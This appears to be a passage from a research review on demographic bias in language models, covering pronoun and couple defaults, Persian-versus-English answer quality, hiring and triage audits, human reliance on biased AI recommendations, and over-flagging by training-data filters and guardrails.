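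Models that preserve a person's stated gender may still assume one when the text gives none. For *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote 640 short texts, which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote as journalism or comedy. When a text used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she" according to stereotype, and leaned towards "he" for neutral terms such as "healthcare worker".

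Some rewrites also assumed that couples consist of a man and a woman. In one text, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband". GPT-4o changed this to "her husband", which made Eli a woman. In another, the writer looks forward to calling Kelsey "my wife", and Gemini turned the writer into a man. The models could have rewritten the text without guessing anyone's gender, so the fact that most people with wives are men doesn't justify the change.

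A model asked for a new story has to make something up. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a short love story about a nurse 201 times and had three other models label the couples. They labelled 99% as different-sex and none as same-sex. If one couple in thirty were same-sex, a fair sample of 201 stories would include about seven such couples, and the chance of getting none would be roughly one in a thousand. When Rios-Sialer made the story begin "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", the same-sex score rose to only 20%. In some of those stories, "his" referred to another man, who was marrying a female nurse. The study used one story prompt and one fairly old model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

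The right default is harder to define. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, scored 22 models partly on the pronouns they chose after sentences such as "My friend is a doctor". A model gets a perfect score on this part only if it uses "he", "she" and each of eight newer pronouns equally often, with "they" left out of the count. It would then use the newer pronouns for 80% of people, which matches no real population. It is more defensible for a model to match the population when writing a batch of stories and to keep to what the user wrote when rewriting text.

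Stories can also reflect a norm about families by portraying those outside it as failures. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) examined stories in several languages about South Asian characters. The stories associated married Hindu men with words such as "love" and "happy", divorced and widowed women with "lose", and Muslim single mothers with "isolate".

Assumptions like these could also cost people money. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024) found that models tend to treat couples as different-sex. It gives the hypothetical example of an advertising system that offers cheap home loans to married couples it identifies from social media. If the model didn't recognise two married women as a couple, they wouldn't see the offer.

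### Worse answers in Persian

ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026), which found that chatbots rejected antisemitism less reliably in Persian than in English, also found differences unrelated to antisemitism. The advocacy group put the same questions to GPT-5, Gemini 3-Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 in both languages, ten times each. ADL gives the number of questions as eight, but its total of 800 answers implies ten. It published example answers and its interpretation of them, but no scores.

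Asked whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a common insult in Persian, Gemini called the term antisemitic in its English answers but mostly discussed geopolitics in its Persian ones. When Grok was asked whether Donald Trump was acting as a puppet for the Jews, it replied in English that there was no credible evidence for this and that the claim echoed a conspiracy theory. One of its Persian answers was that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense".

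The answers also differed in basic quality. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links to sources, while its Persian answers contained none. Answering in English in mid-March, Claude described the war between the United States and Iran and gave the number of Americans killed. One of its Persian answers stated that there was officially no direct war between the two countries.

The evidence about antisemitism is weaker. ADL wrote the questions with a conspiracy-minded user in mind and applied what it calls a Western framework for identifying antisemitism. It used a Gemini model to translate the Persian answers, and a Persian speaker checked only a random 20 and some of those it quotes. The title of its press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), is stronger than these methods support. But counting links requires no translation,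 and news that a war had started matters even to readers who disagree with ADL about antisemitism. Anthropic also acknowledges, in a passage ADL quotes, that Claude's "performance varies by language".

Refusal rates can also differ between dialects of English, as Haq and Saldías found for African American English. Fewer refusals help someone with an innocent question, but they also mean that a safeguard may work less well in that dialect.

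### Whether models preserve the norms of the past

A model may keep the norms of the period its training text came from, which Weidinger and colleagues call a "frozen moment". It could then also slow social change by producing large amounts of text in the old style.

Suppose a corpus contains equal amounts of text from each of the last 20 years. Writers used "firefighter" instead of "fireman" 10% of the time for the first 18 years, then 50% of the time in the last two. "Firefighter" makes up only 14% of uses over the whole corpus, so when the context doesn't indicate a date, a model trained on it will use "fireman" far more often than current writers do. Retraining with newer text helps slowly because the old text is still in the corpus.

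The pronoun tests may be an example. English speakers have called strangers "they" since about the 1300s, but using "they" for a named person of known gender is much newer. Ovalle and colleagues found that the older models they tested handled "they" better after a phrase such as "the cellist in my orchestra" than after a name. Studies of human readers show the same pattern, so the models may simply have learned English usage from partway through this change.

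Since then, models have clearly become better at using the pronouns that users state. Tang and colleagues credit larger models, better training data and post-training, but their test can't separate these causes. Defaults have changed less, as the rewrites and the nurse stories show. Post-training may even make defaults more rigid. Rios-Sialer cites several studies in which post-trained models produced less varied output than their base models. Post-training also reflects the period in which it was done, since it teaches models the preferences that raters and developers held at the time.

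Weidinger and colleagues also suggested retrieval, which lets a system use new text without retraining by looking up documents as it answers. ADL's results suggest that this works well for news in English but unreliably in Persian, although ADL doesn't know why the Persian answers were out of date. Retrieval seems less likely to change norms. An article can correct a statement about the war, but a request for a love story gives the system no reason to look up how many nurses are men.

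### Scarce text or oppressive text

Pakistan's low probability and the poor results for "xe", like the Czech speaker's problem with dolphins, come mainly from scarce training text. Adding more text or aiming training at the gap helps. When Schwöbel and colleagues trained GPT-2 directly to match the numbers of English speakers, its erasure score fell to a low level, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose by only about 5%. The improvement was smaller for prompts with unfamiliar verbs, so the model had partly learned to answer a particular kind of question. For pronouns, Ovalle and colleagues suggest training on more examples with named people and changing how models split the newer words into tokens.

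More text of the same kind would not improve the portrayal of divorced women in the South Asian stories. If existing writing treats divorce as a disgrace, a larger sample will reinforce that view in the model. The nurse stories fall in between. Most nurses are women and most couples are different-sex, so accurate text would produce the default, and the way models generate text could then turn a large majority in the corpus into nearly all of the characters. In a case like that, I would look at post-training and sampling before the corpus.

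In Persian, the two causes are hard to separate. ADL argues that models have less Persian text to learn from, and that this text repeats antisemitic ideas more often than it challenges them. Adding ordinary Persian web pages would probably improve the answers about the war but also add more uses of "Jewlike" as an everyday insult. Deleting every page with the insult would make Persian text even scarcer, and the model might never learn what the word implies. Persian writing that explains why the word is an insult would help with both problems. ADL would rather developers hold their models to the same standard in every language, since the English answers show that the models already contain the knowledge.

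## Hiring and other decisions about people

Researchers have tested language models for allocational harm mostly in hiring, because economists had already developed a way to test human employers.

### The paired-application audit

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. They randomly assigned each CV a name more common among White Americans, such as Emily or Greg, or one more common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Employers called back about 9.7% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in experience or education can't explain the gap.

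Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) repeated the experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They reported that applicants with Black-sounding names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the difference at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

This difference is the callback gap:

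$$\Delta = \big[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{White}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Black})\big] \times 100$$

When researchers give a model pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, most pairs get the same answer twice and add nothing to the gap. Only the "discordant" pairs matter. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant advances, *c* the number in which only the Black-named one does, and *n* the number of all pairs, the gap is 100 × (*b* − *c*)/*n*. McNemar's test checks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain:

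$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

If names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

American regulators also use a selection ratio, which is the lower of two groups' success rates divided by the higher. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study had a ratio of 6.5/9.7, or 0.67.

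### A gap that changed direction

Gao and colleagues applied this method to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. They gave each model the company, job title, location and date of the advertisement, followed by one applicant's profile, and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a telephone interview.

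Across 24,024 pairs of applicants, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, since McNemar's statistic is about 186 with continuity correction.

A model that advances nearly all applicants can pass the four-fifths test and still distribute its few rejections unfairly. GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" for 91% of all applicants, including roughly 92% of those with White-sounding names and 90% of those with Black-sounding names. The selection ratio is about 0.98, well above the 0.8 that the test requires. But the model rejected about 10% of Black-named applicants and 8% of White-named ones, so a Black-sounding name raised the chance of rejection by about a quarter.

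The table lists the gaps for all the models, from oldest to newest. A positive figure means the model favoured White-named or male applicants, and "unclear" marks gaps that Gao and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (unclear) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
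| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 (unclear) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (unclear) |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.16 (unclear) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

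No model released after 2023 clearly favoured White-named or male applicants, and most favoured Black-named and female ones. Three of the smallest gaps (Gemini and Grok on race, Gemma on gender) could be due to chance, given the number of tests. Only Claude 3 Haiku's gender result fails the four-fifths test. It advanced about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79.

Gao and colleagues suggest that models went from favouring White applicants to favouring Black ones, and then moved towards neutrality as developers improved their training. OpenAI's three models fit this pattern. The other companies' models fit it less well, since GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-named applicants.

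The claim about 2023 is also based on a single model. A yes/no answer doesn't show any preference too weak to change the decision. The researchers gave the models no description of the job's duties and switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini, although employers may leave it on.

### Why audits disagree

Other hiring audits have found a preference for White men, a preference for Black women, or no preference. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how researchers use the model and what they ask it to do.

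Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that don't answer questions. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and a program then ranks CVs by how closely their lists match the list for the job description:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

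The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Changing only the name on a CV changes its list slightly, which can move it up or down the ranking. According to a University of Washington summary, the three models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. These percentages measure how often a group was favoured, not by how much, so they aren't comparable with a callback gap.

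Developers train embedding models to match texts, not to act as fair-minded assistants, which may be why these models showed the older pattern of bias when chatbots were starting to show the opposite one. In Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan argue that tests of open models could approximate the effects of commercial hiring systems. That depends on whether a company built its system on similar models and what else it added.

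Scores can reveal differences that yes/no answers miss. Jiafu An and three colleagues had five chatbots score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100 (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). Compared with White men who had the same qualifications, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more, White women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less. Averaged over men and women, Black applicants scored only about 0.07 points lower than White applicants, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancels the penalty for Black men. An audit that reports race and gender separately could miss that penalty.

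GPT-3.5 favoured women in An and colleagues' experiment but men in Gao and colleagues' audit. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, and the two teams used different CVs, prompts and answer formats, so either the model version or the study design could explain the difference. Either way, the direction of bias in 2023 varied more than one model's yes/no answers suggest.

The direction of bias can even vary between questions about the same applicant. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models from 2023 and 2024 how qualified a candidate was, whether they would hire the candidate, and what they would pay. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, but most offered women less money. The pay difference across all industries was under three cents on the dollar. An employer who tested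 only the hiring question would conclude that the model favoured women.

#### What a company adds to the prompt

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when simple prompts told models not to discriminate. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Mistral Small's racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

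The description of Meta's culture praised diversity, which might seem to explain the result. But when Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash still favoured the same groups by similar amounts. Asking the three models to reason step by step removed the racial gap with the Meta description. Telling them to accept only the top 10% brought it back. (For that last test, the researchers used an older version of Claude.)

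The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they changed the applicant's apparent race or gender. Its explanations never gave either as a reason and contained only ordinary comments about skills and experience.

Removing names from CVs did not solve the problem either. The models also favoured applicants who listed membership of an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. A college can signal things other than race, so Karvonen and Marks used a form of steering to test whether race mattered. They found a direction *u* in the model's activations that separated Black from White people in a different set of texts, and then moved every activation *v* to the midpoint *b* along that direction:

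$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose activations average 5 along this direction for one group and 3 for the other. The formula moves both groups to the midpoint, 4, and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged. The researchers did this for both race and gender, which reduced the gaps, including the one between colleges, to less than 2.5 points. The models were therefore probably using information about race even when the CV did not state it.

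The wording of the job advertisement may matter too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, a 2026 study of hiring in Japan, cites earlier work in which ChatGPT's evaluations of candidates followed the gendered language of job descriptions.

#### Whether the better candidate wins

Most audits compare applicants with identical qualifications, but employers usually have to choose between people whose qualifications differ. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of CVs in which one candidate had all the other's qualifications plus one to three more that the job called for. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 96% of the time on average. When the candidates differed by only one qualification, GPT-5 picked the better one 83% to 90% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B did so 50% of the time or less, though Llama nearly always erred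 by declining to choose. Accuracy was about nine percentage points lower on average for real CVs.

When two candidates were equally qualified and the models had to choose one, they generally picked White men least often, though GPT-5 chose almost evenly. When the candidates were not equally qualified, the models' errors favoured each group at similar rates. This suggests that the models used race and gender mostly to break ties, which could still decide many outcomes when a job has hundreds of similar applicants.

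#### The form of the answer and the order of the list

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) adapts Castleman and colleagues' approach to 14 jobs in India and compares six ways of asking for a judgement. Yes/no answers were the least sensitive of the three single-rating formats. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV lowered MiniMax-M3's score from 72 to about 60, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. A small gap in yes/no answers may therefore hide a larger difference in how a model rates people.

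Roy and colleagues found that scores for Indian surnames from legally protected castes and tribes did not differ significantly from scores for other surnames. For names common in the United States, three of the four models showed no clear differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra had 29 significant differences between groups. For example, it gave the same surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper's introduction reports "little or no bias in any of the LLMs", which is hard to reconcile with Nemotron-3-Ultra's results.

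A candidate's position in a list often mattered more than their name. When Roy and colleagues showed two CVs together, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of the models chose it less than half the time when it came first. The earlier *Fragile preferences* found that GPT-4o mini chose women over equally qualified men 55% of the time, but chose the candidate in its preferred position 93% of the time. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, this preference could cause ethnic bias, because the surnames of some ethnic groups are concentrated at one end of the alphabet.

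Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a reliable difference. In hiring, the callback gap between Black-named and White-named applicants was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The largest effect they measured was a small advantage for whichever candidate came first, although it was not reliably larger than the largest demographic effect. Roy and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction, so an employer can't assume every model favours the same position.

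When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four applications that were identical except for names from four racial groups, every model ranked them equal. When the researchers then asked what the request had been for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. But the models also ranked applications equal when they differed only in a hobby, so the ties aren't evidence of a hidden racial preference. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker applicants, the models almost never identified it unprompted, and there was still no clear racial difference.

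This is the best evidence that some current models treat names fairly in simple tests. It doesn't show how they behave with a company's full instructions, because the prompts were deliberately minimal, and Karvonen and Marks found bias only after adding detail to their prompts.

### Medical triage

Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 descriptions of emergency patients and paired each with 40 names that signalled race and gender. The models scored each patient from 1 to 5, decided whether to escalate the case, and ranked patients in groups of four by priority. In the disguised rankings, cases varied in seriousness, and each racial group appeared equally often at each level of seriousness and in each place on the list, which separates the effect of a name from the effect of a worse illness.

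The models escalated 36% of the cases, with no clear difference between groups. The scores also ruled out a difference as large as the 0.09 points an earlier study found between racial groups in charity applications.

The ranking test was less sensitive. The researchers checked what it could detect by adding artificial disparities to the results. When they added a shift of 0.5 positions, the test estimated 0.48. When they added a shift of 0.1, it estimated 0.08, with a margin of error that included zero. The test could have missed a real disadvantage of up to about 0.23 positions. That would be like moving a patient down one place in nearly a quarter of rankings, which could matter in a crowded emergency department.

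Jia and colleagues' work on associations found more worrying results for medical decisions. But their test forced a choice between two people, while Vohra and Ravikiran mostly let models judge each patient alone and allowed ties. Neither study followed real patients. Names also reveal less about a patient than a doctor's notes, which may contain details such as dialect, housing or insurance.

### Whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

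Most companies that use AI in hiring keep a person involved. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies let AI reject applicants without human review. If reviewers noticed and corrected a model's bias, the bias would do applicants little harm.

Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them White men and two of them Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified, which let the researchers exclude participants who weren't paying attention. Because participants had to choose three people, most valid choices included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

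Everyone chose first without advice, and then with recommendations that the researchers had written to look like an AI system's. Some recommendations treated the groups equally, some were moderately biased, and some were extremely biased. The moderate bias was mostly based on how real embedding models had ranked similar CVs. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

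| Recommendations | How often the "AI" favoured White candidates | How often people chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even those who said the recommendations were poor or unimportant changed their choices under some conditions. Taking an Implicit Association Test beforehand made participants about 13% more likely to select candidates who went against racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

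The experiment probably shows people's reliance on the system's advice at its strongest. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice, and they would never have to work with the person they chose. A recruiter with more time and a clearly stronger applicant might overrule the system. But Castleman and colleagues' results suggest that models' biases matter most when candidates are equally qualified, and a reviewer is least likely to notice an error in those cases.

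### What the reversal means for the causal claim

Prejudiced training text alone does not determine how models treat applicants. Web text still contains much of the same prejudice, yet most of the recent models don't favour White men. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found a slight preference for women and non-White candidates, and suggest that it comes from post-training meant to correct bias. Gao and colleagues offer the same explanation.

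This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it. Developers also changed their training corpora, filters and model sizes between 2023 and 2026. GPT-3.5 had also been through post-training, so its preference for White-sounding names does not directly measure the effect of pretraining. Researchers could run the same audit on the base and finished versions of an open model. If the base version favoured White men and the finished one did not, post-training would be the likely cause.

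The reversal also doesn't rule out harm from the training text. A model might still have learned the old associations and apply them when something less obvious than a name signals the group, as dialect did in Hofmann and colleagues' tasks on jobs and sentencing. The hiring audits here mostly use names, which are an obvious thing for a developer to test. These audits provide little evidence of how a model would treat an applicant who writes a covering letter in African American English.

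Favouring Black and female applicants when qualifications are equal is also an allocational harm, because it denies interviews to White and male applicants without good reason. Its link to prejudiced text is much weaker, though. The model may have learned from the text which groups face discrimination, then learned in post-training to overcompensate. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Weidinger and colleagues made: training text lets a model recognise groups and form associations with them, but later training and the design of the task largely determine who gains or loses.

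### Real applicants and the law

None of these model audits involved real job applicants. An and colleagues estimate that GPT-3.5's bias could affect the prospects of about 150,000 Black men in the United States. They combined the model's scores for invented CVs with the size of the labour force, and assumed that employers used the model for entry-level jobs and advanced everyone who scored at least 80. With that cutoff, Black men's chance of advancing fell by 1.4 percentage points. The estimate shows how a small difference in scores could affect many people, but it isn't a count of people who lost jobs.

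Employers and software companies hold the records that could document a real loss, such as applicants' scores and how the employer used them. A lawsuit can force these companies and employers to hand over some of the records.

The most important case is against Workday, whose software many large American employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the company in 2023, saying that employers using its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claims. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a judge ruled that Workday, which denies discriminating, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

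The ruling allows those claims to go forward but does not establish that anyone lost a job because of the software. Even if the applicants win, the case may provide little evidence about language models trained on prejudiced text. Mobley's applications go back to 2017, before employers had chatbots to screen CVs, and an algorithm can learn bias from a company's past hiring, as Amazon's did.

The source of the bias matters less in court than in research. Under American civil rights law, applicants can challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, without having to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order did not change the statute, and private lawsuits such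 as Mobley's can continue.

Some states and cities also regulate the use of AI in employment decisions. California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Since January 2026, an Illinois law has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it.

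The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so their makers must assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The Act also requires human oversight. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that human oversight will not be enough unless the person responsible has the time and information to disagree with the system.

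New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Employers must publish selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and its rules define this category narrowly. An employer may therefore fall outside the law if its recruiters formally weigh a model's score alongside other factors, even if they almost always follow the model's recommendation.

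## Filters and guardrails, and whose speech they remove

Developers try to keep hateful text away from users at two points. Pretraining filters remove documents before a model learns from them. A guardrail is a separate model that checks prompts and answers during use and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Both make mistakes, many of which affect writing by or about the groups that hateful text targets.

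### One sentence and three checks

Suppose a page on a clinic's website contains the sentence "We run sex education classes for gay and transgender adults." The word list used to filter C4 includes "sex", and the filter ignores the words around a match, so it would delete the whole page.

A toxicity classifier scores the whole sentence, but the word "gay" can still raise the score of harmless text. Suppose 40% of the training comments containing that word are insults, compared with 10% of all training comments. If the rest of the sentence gives no evidence either way, the classifier will give it a score of about 0.4, and a filter with a threshold of 0.3 will remove it.

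Most current guardrails are language models that check a text against forbidden categories, such as hate or sexual content, and label it "safe" or "unsafe". A guardrail may well correctly identify a text as a clinic's notice about a class for transgender people. But if "transgender" appeared mostly in pornography in its training data, it may still label the notice "unsafe", and a chatbot that uses the guardrail will refuse to answer a user who asks about such classes.

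### How classifiers learned to flag dialects and identities

Some speakers of African American English say "I saw his ass yesterday" where others say "I saw him yesterday". In 2019, Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced errors like this to the people who label the training data.

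A classifier trained on about 25,000 labelled tweets wrongly marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white Americans. Overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem, because it was higher for African American English (94% against 88%). These figures imply that the labellers had called at least 87% of the tweets in African American English offensive, so a classifier could be accurate on them by marking nearly all of them offensive.

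The researchers then asked new raters whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and the raters said yes 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33% when the researchers told raters the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30% when they asked raters to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily right.

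Word lists had a similar effect on training data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the documents that C4's word list had removed. The list was originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics.

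The list was most likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientations. In a small manual check, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% in English associated with white Americans. These rates are approximate because a program trained on tweets estimated the dialects, but the gap is very large.

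### What detoxified models lost

In 2021, two teams showed that models can inherit these errors. Xu, Pathak and colleagues, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2. One method multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in English typical of white Americans, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in English typical of white Americans. At the strongest setting of another method, the ratio rose to almost 400.

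All four methods learned from labelled comments. Many of the insults in such data target minorities, and raters often misjudge African American English, so the methods treated both identity words and the dialect as signs of toxicity. People who compared the models' continuations found that the treated models were more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar damage after filtering the training text. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, removing documents that scored above a chosen Perspective toxicity threshold. The strictest, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but with filtering, loss (prediction error) rose more for sentences about women.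 Among ethnic groups, loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

Human raters agreed that filtering and other methods made the model's output less toxic. But after the strongest measures, they judged most of the outputs that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5. Further attempts to lower the score might therefore have removed mentions of gay people more than abuse.

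Loss can also fail to reveal this kind of bias. Suppose a program discards some of a model's outputs but lets any given text through with a probability of at least ε. Welbl and colleagues prove that, for a text of *n* tokens, this can raise the loss per token by at most

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

If the program discards 99% of texts about women and nothing else, ε is 0.01. For texts of 100 tokens, the loss can then rise by at most 0.046, which is small compared with the model's loss of about 3.4 on sentences about actors. A model could therefore almost stop writing about women with little change in its loss.

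### An audit of seven systems

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested newer systems alongside old ones. They ran four filters over the sentences that mentioned a gender or a place of origin in about 103,000 English documents from Common Crawl. Two were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms (the list used to filter C4). The other two were classifiers, one that developers had used to clean the open corpus Dolma and HateBERT, which was trained on text from banned Reddit forums. At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences.

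The team then gave the sentences to three guardrails of about 8 billion parameters each: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which comes from a research benchmark. The table shows how often each system flagged mentions of different groups.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
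| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The sexual word list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. The other three filters showed no such pattern, so the paper's conclusion that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups is too broad.

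These rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't mean that the sexual word list removes three-quarters of all writing about transgender people. The earlier audit by Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the sexual word list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of all mentions of named people, depending on the group, while a slur list and three classifiers each removed less than 1%. The sexual word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men.

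The audit also can't show whether the mention of a group or the rest of the sentence triggered the guardrails. If mentions of transgender people on the web appear in pornography more often than mentions of other groups do, a guardrail that forbids sexual content will flag those mentions more often, even if the word "transgender" has no effect. Changing only that word in each sentence and running the guardrails again would show whether it has an effect.

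#### The Central American result

Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% of the sentences that mentioned people or places from Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Stranisci and colleagues don't give a cause, but their other results suggest that sexual words may have triggered the filters. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of the same sentences, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% and the slur list 0.2%.

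Nearly all these sentences therefore contained a sexual term, which was probably why they were in the sample. Other regions fit this explanation. For sentences about East Asia, the sexual word list flagged 82.2% and Qwen3Guard flagged 82.7%. For Western Europe, the figures were 46.4% and 37.9%. The results for Central America could be so uniform because a few adult sites repeated similar text. Counting the separate documents and reading a sample would help check this. Until that is done, the result is poor evidence that a guardrail would block an ordinary sentence about the region, such as "My grandmother grew up in Guatemala."

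#### Whether people would remove the same text

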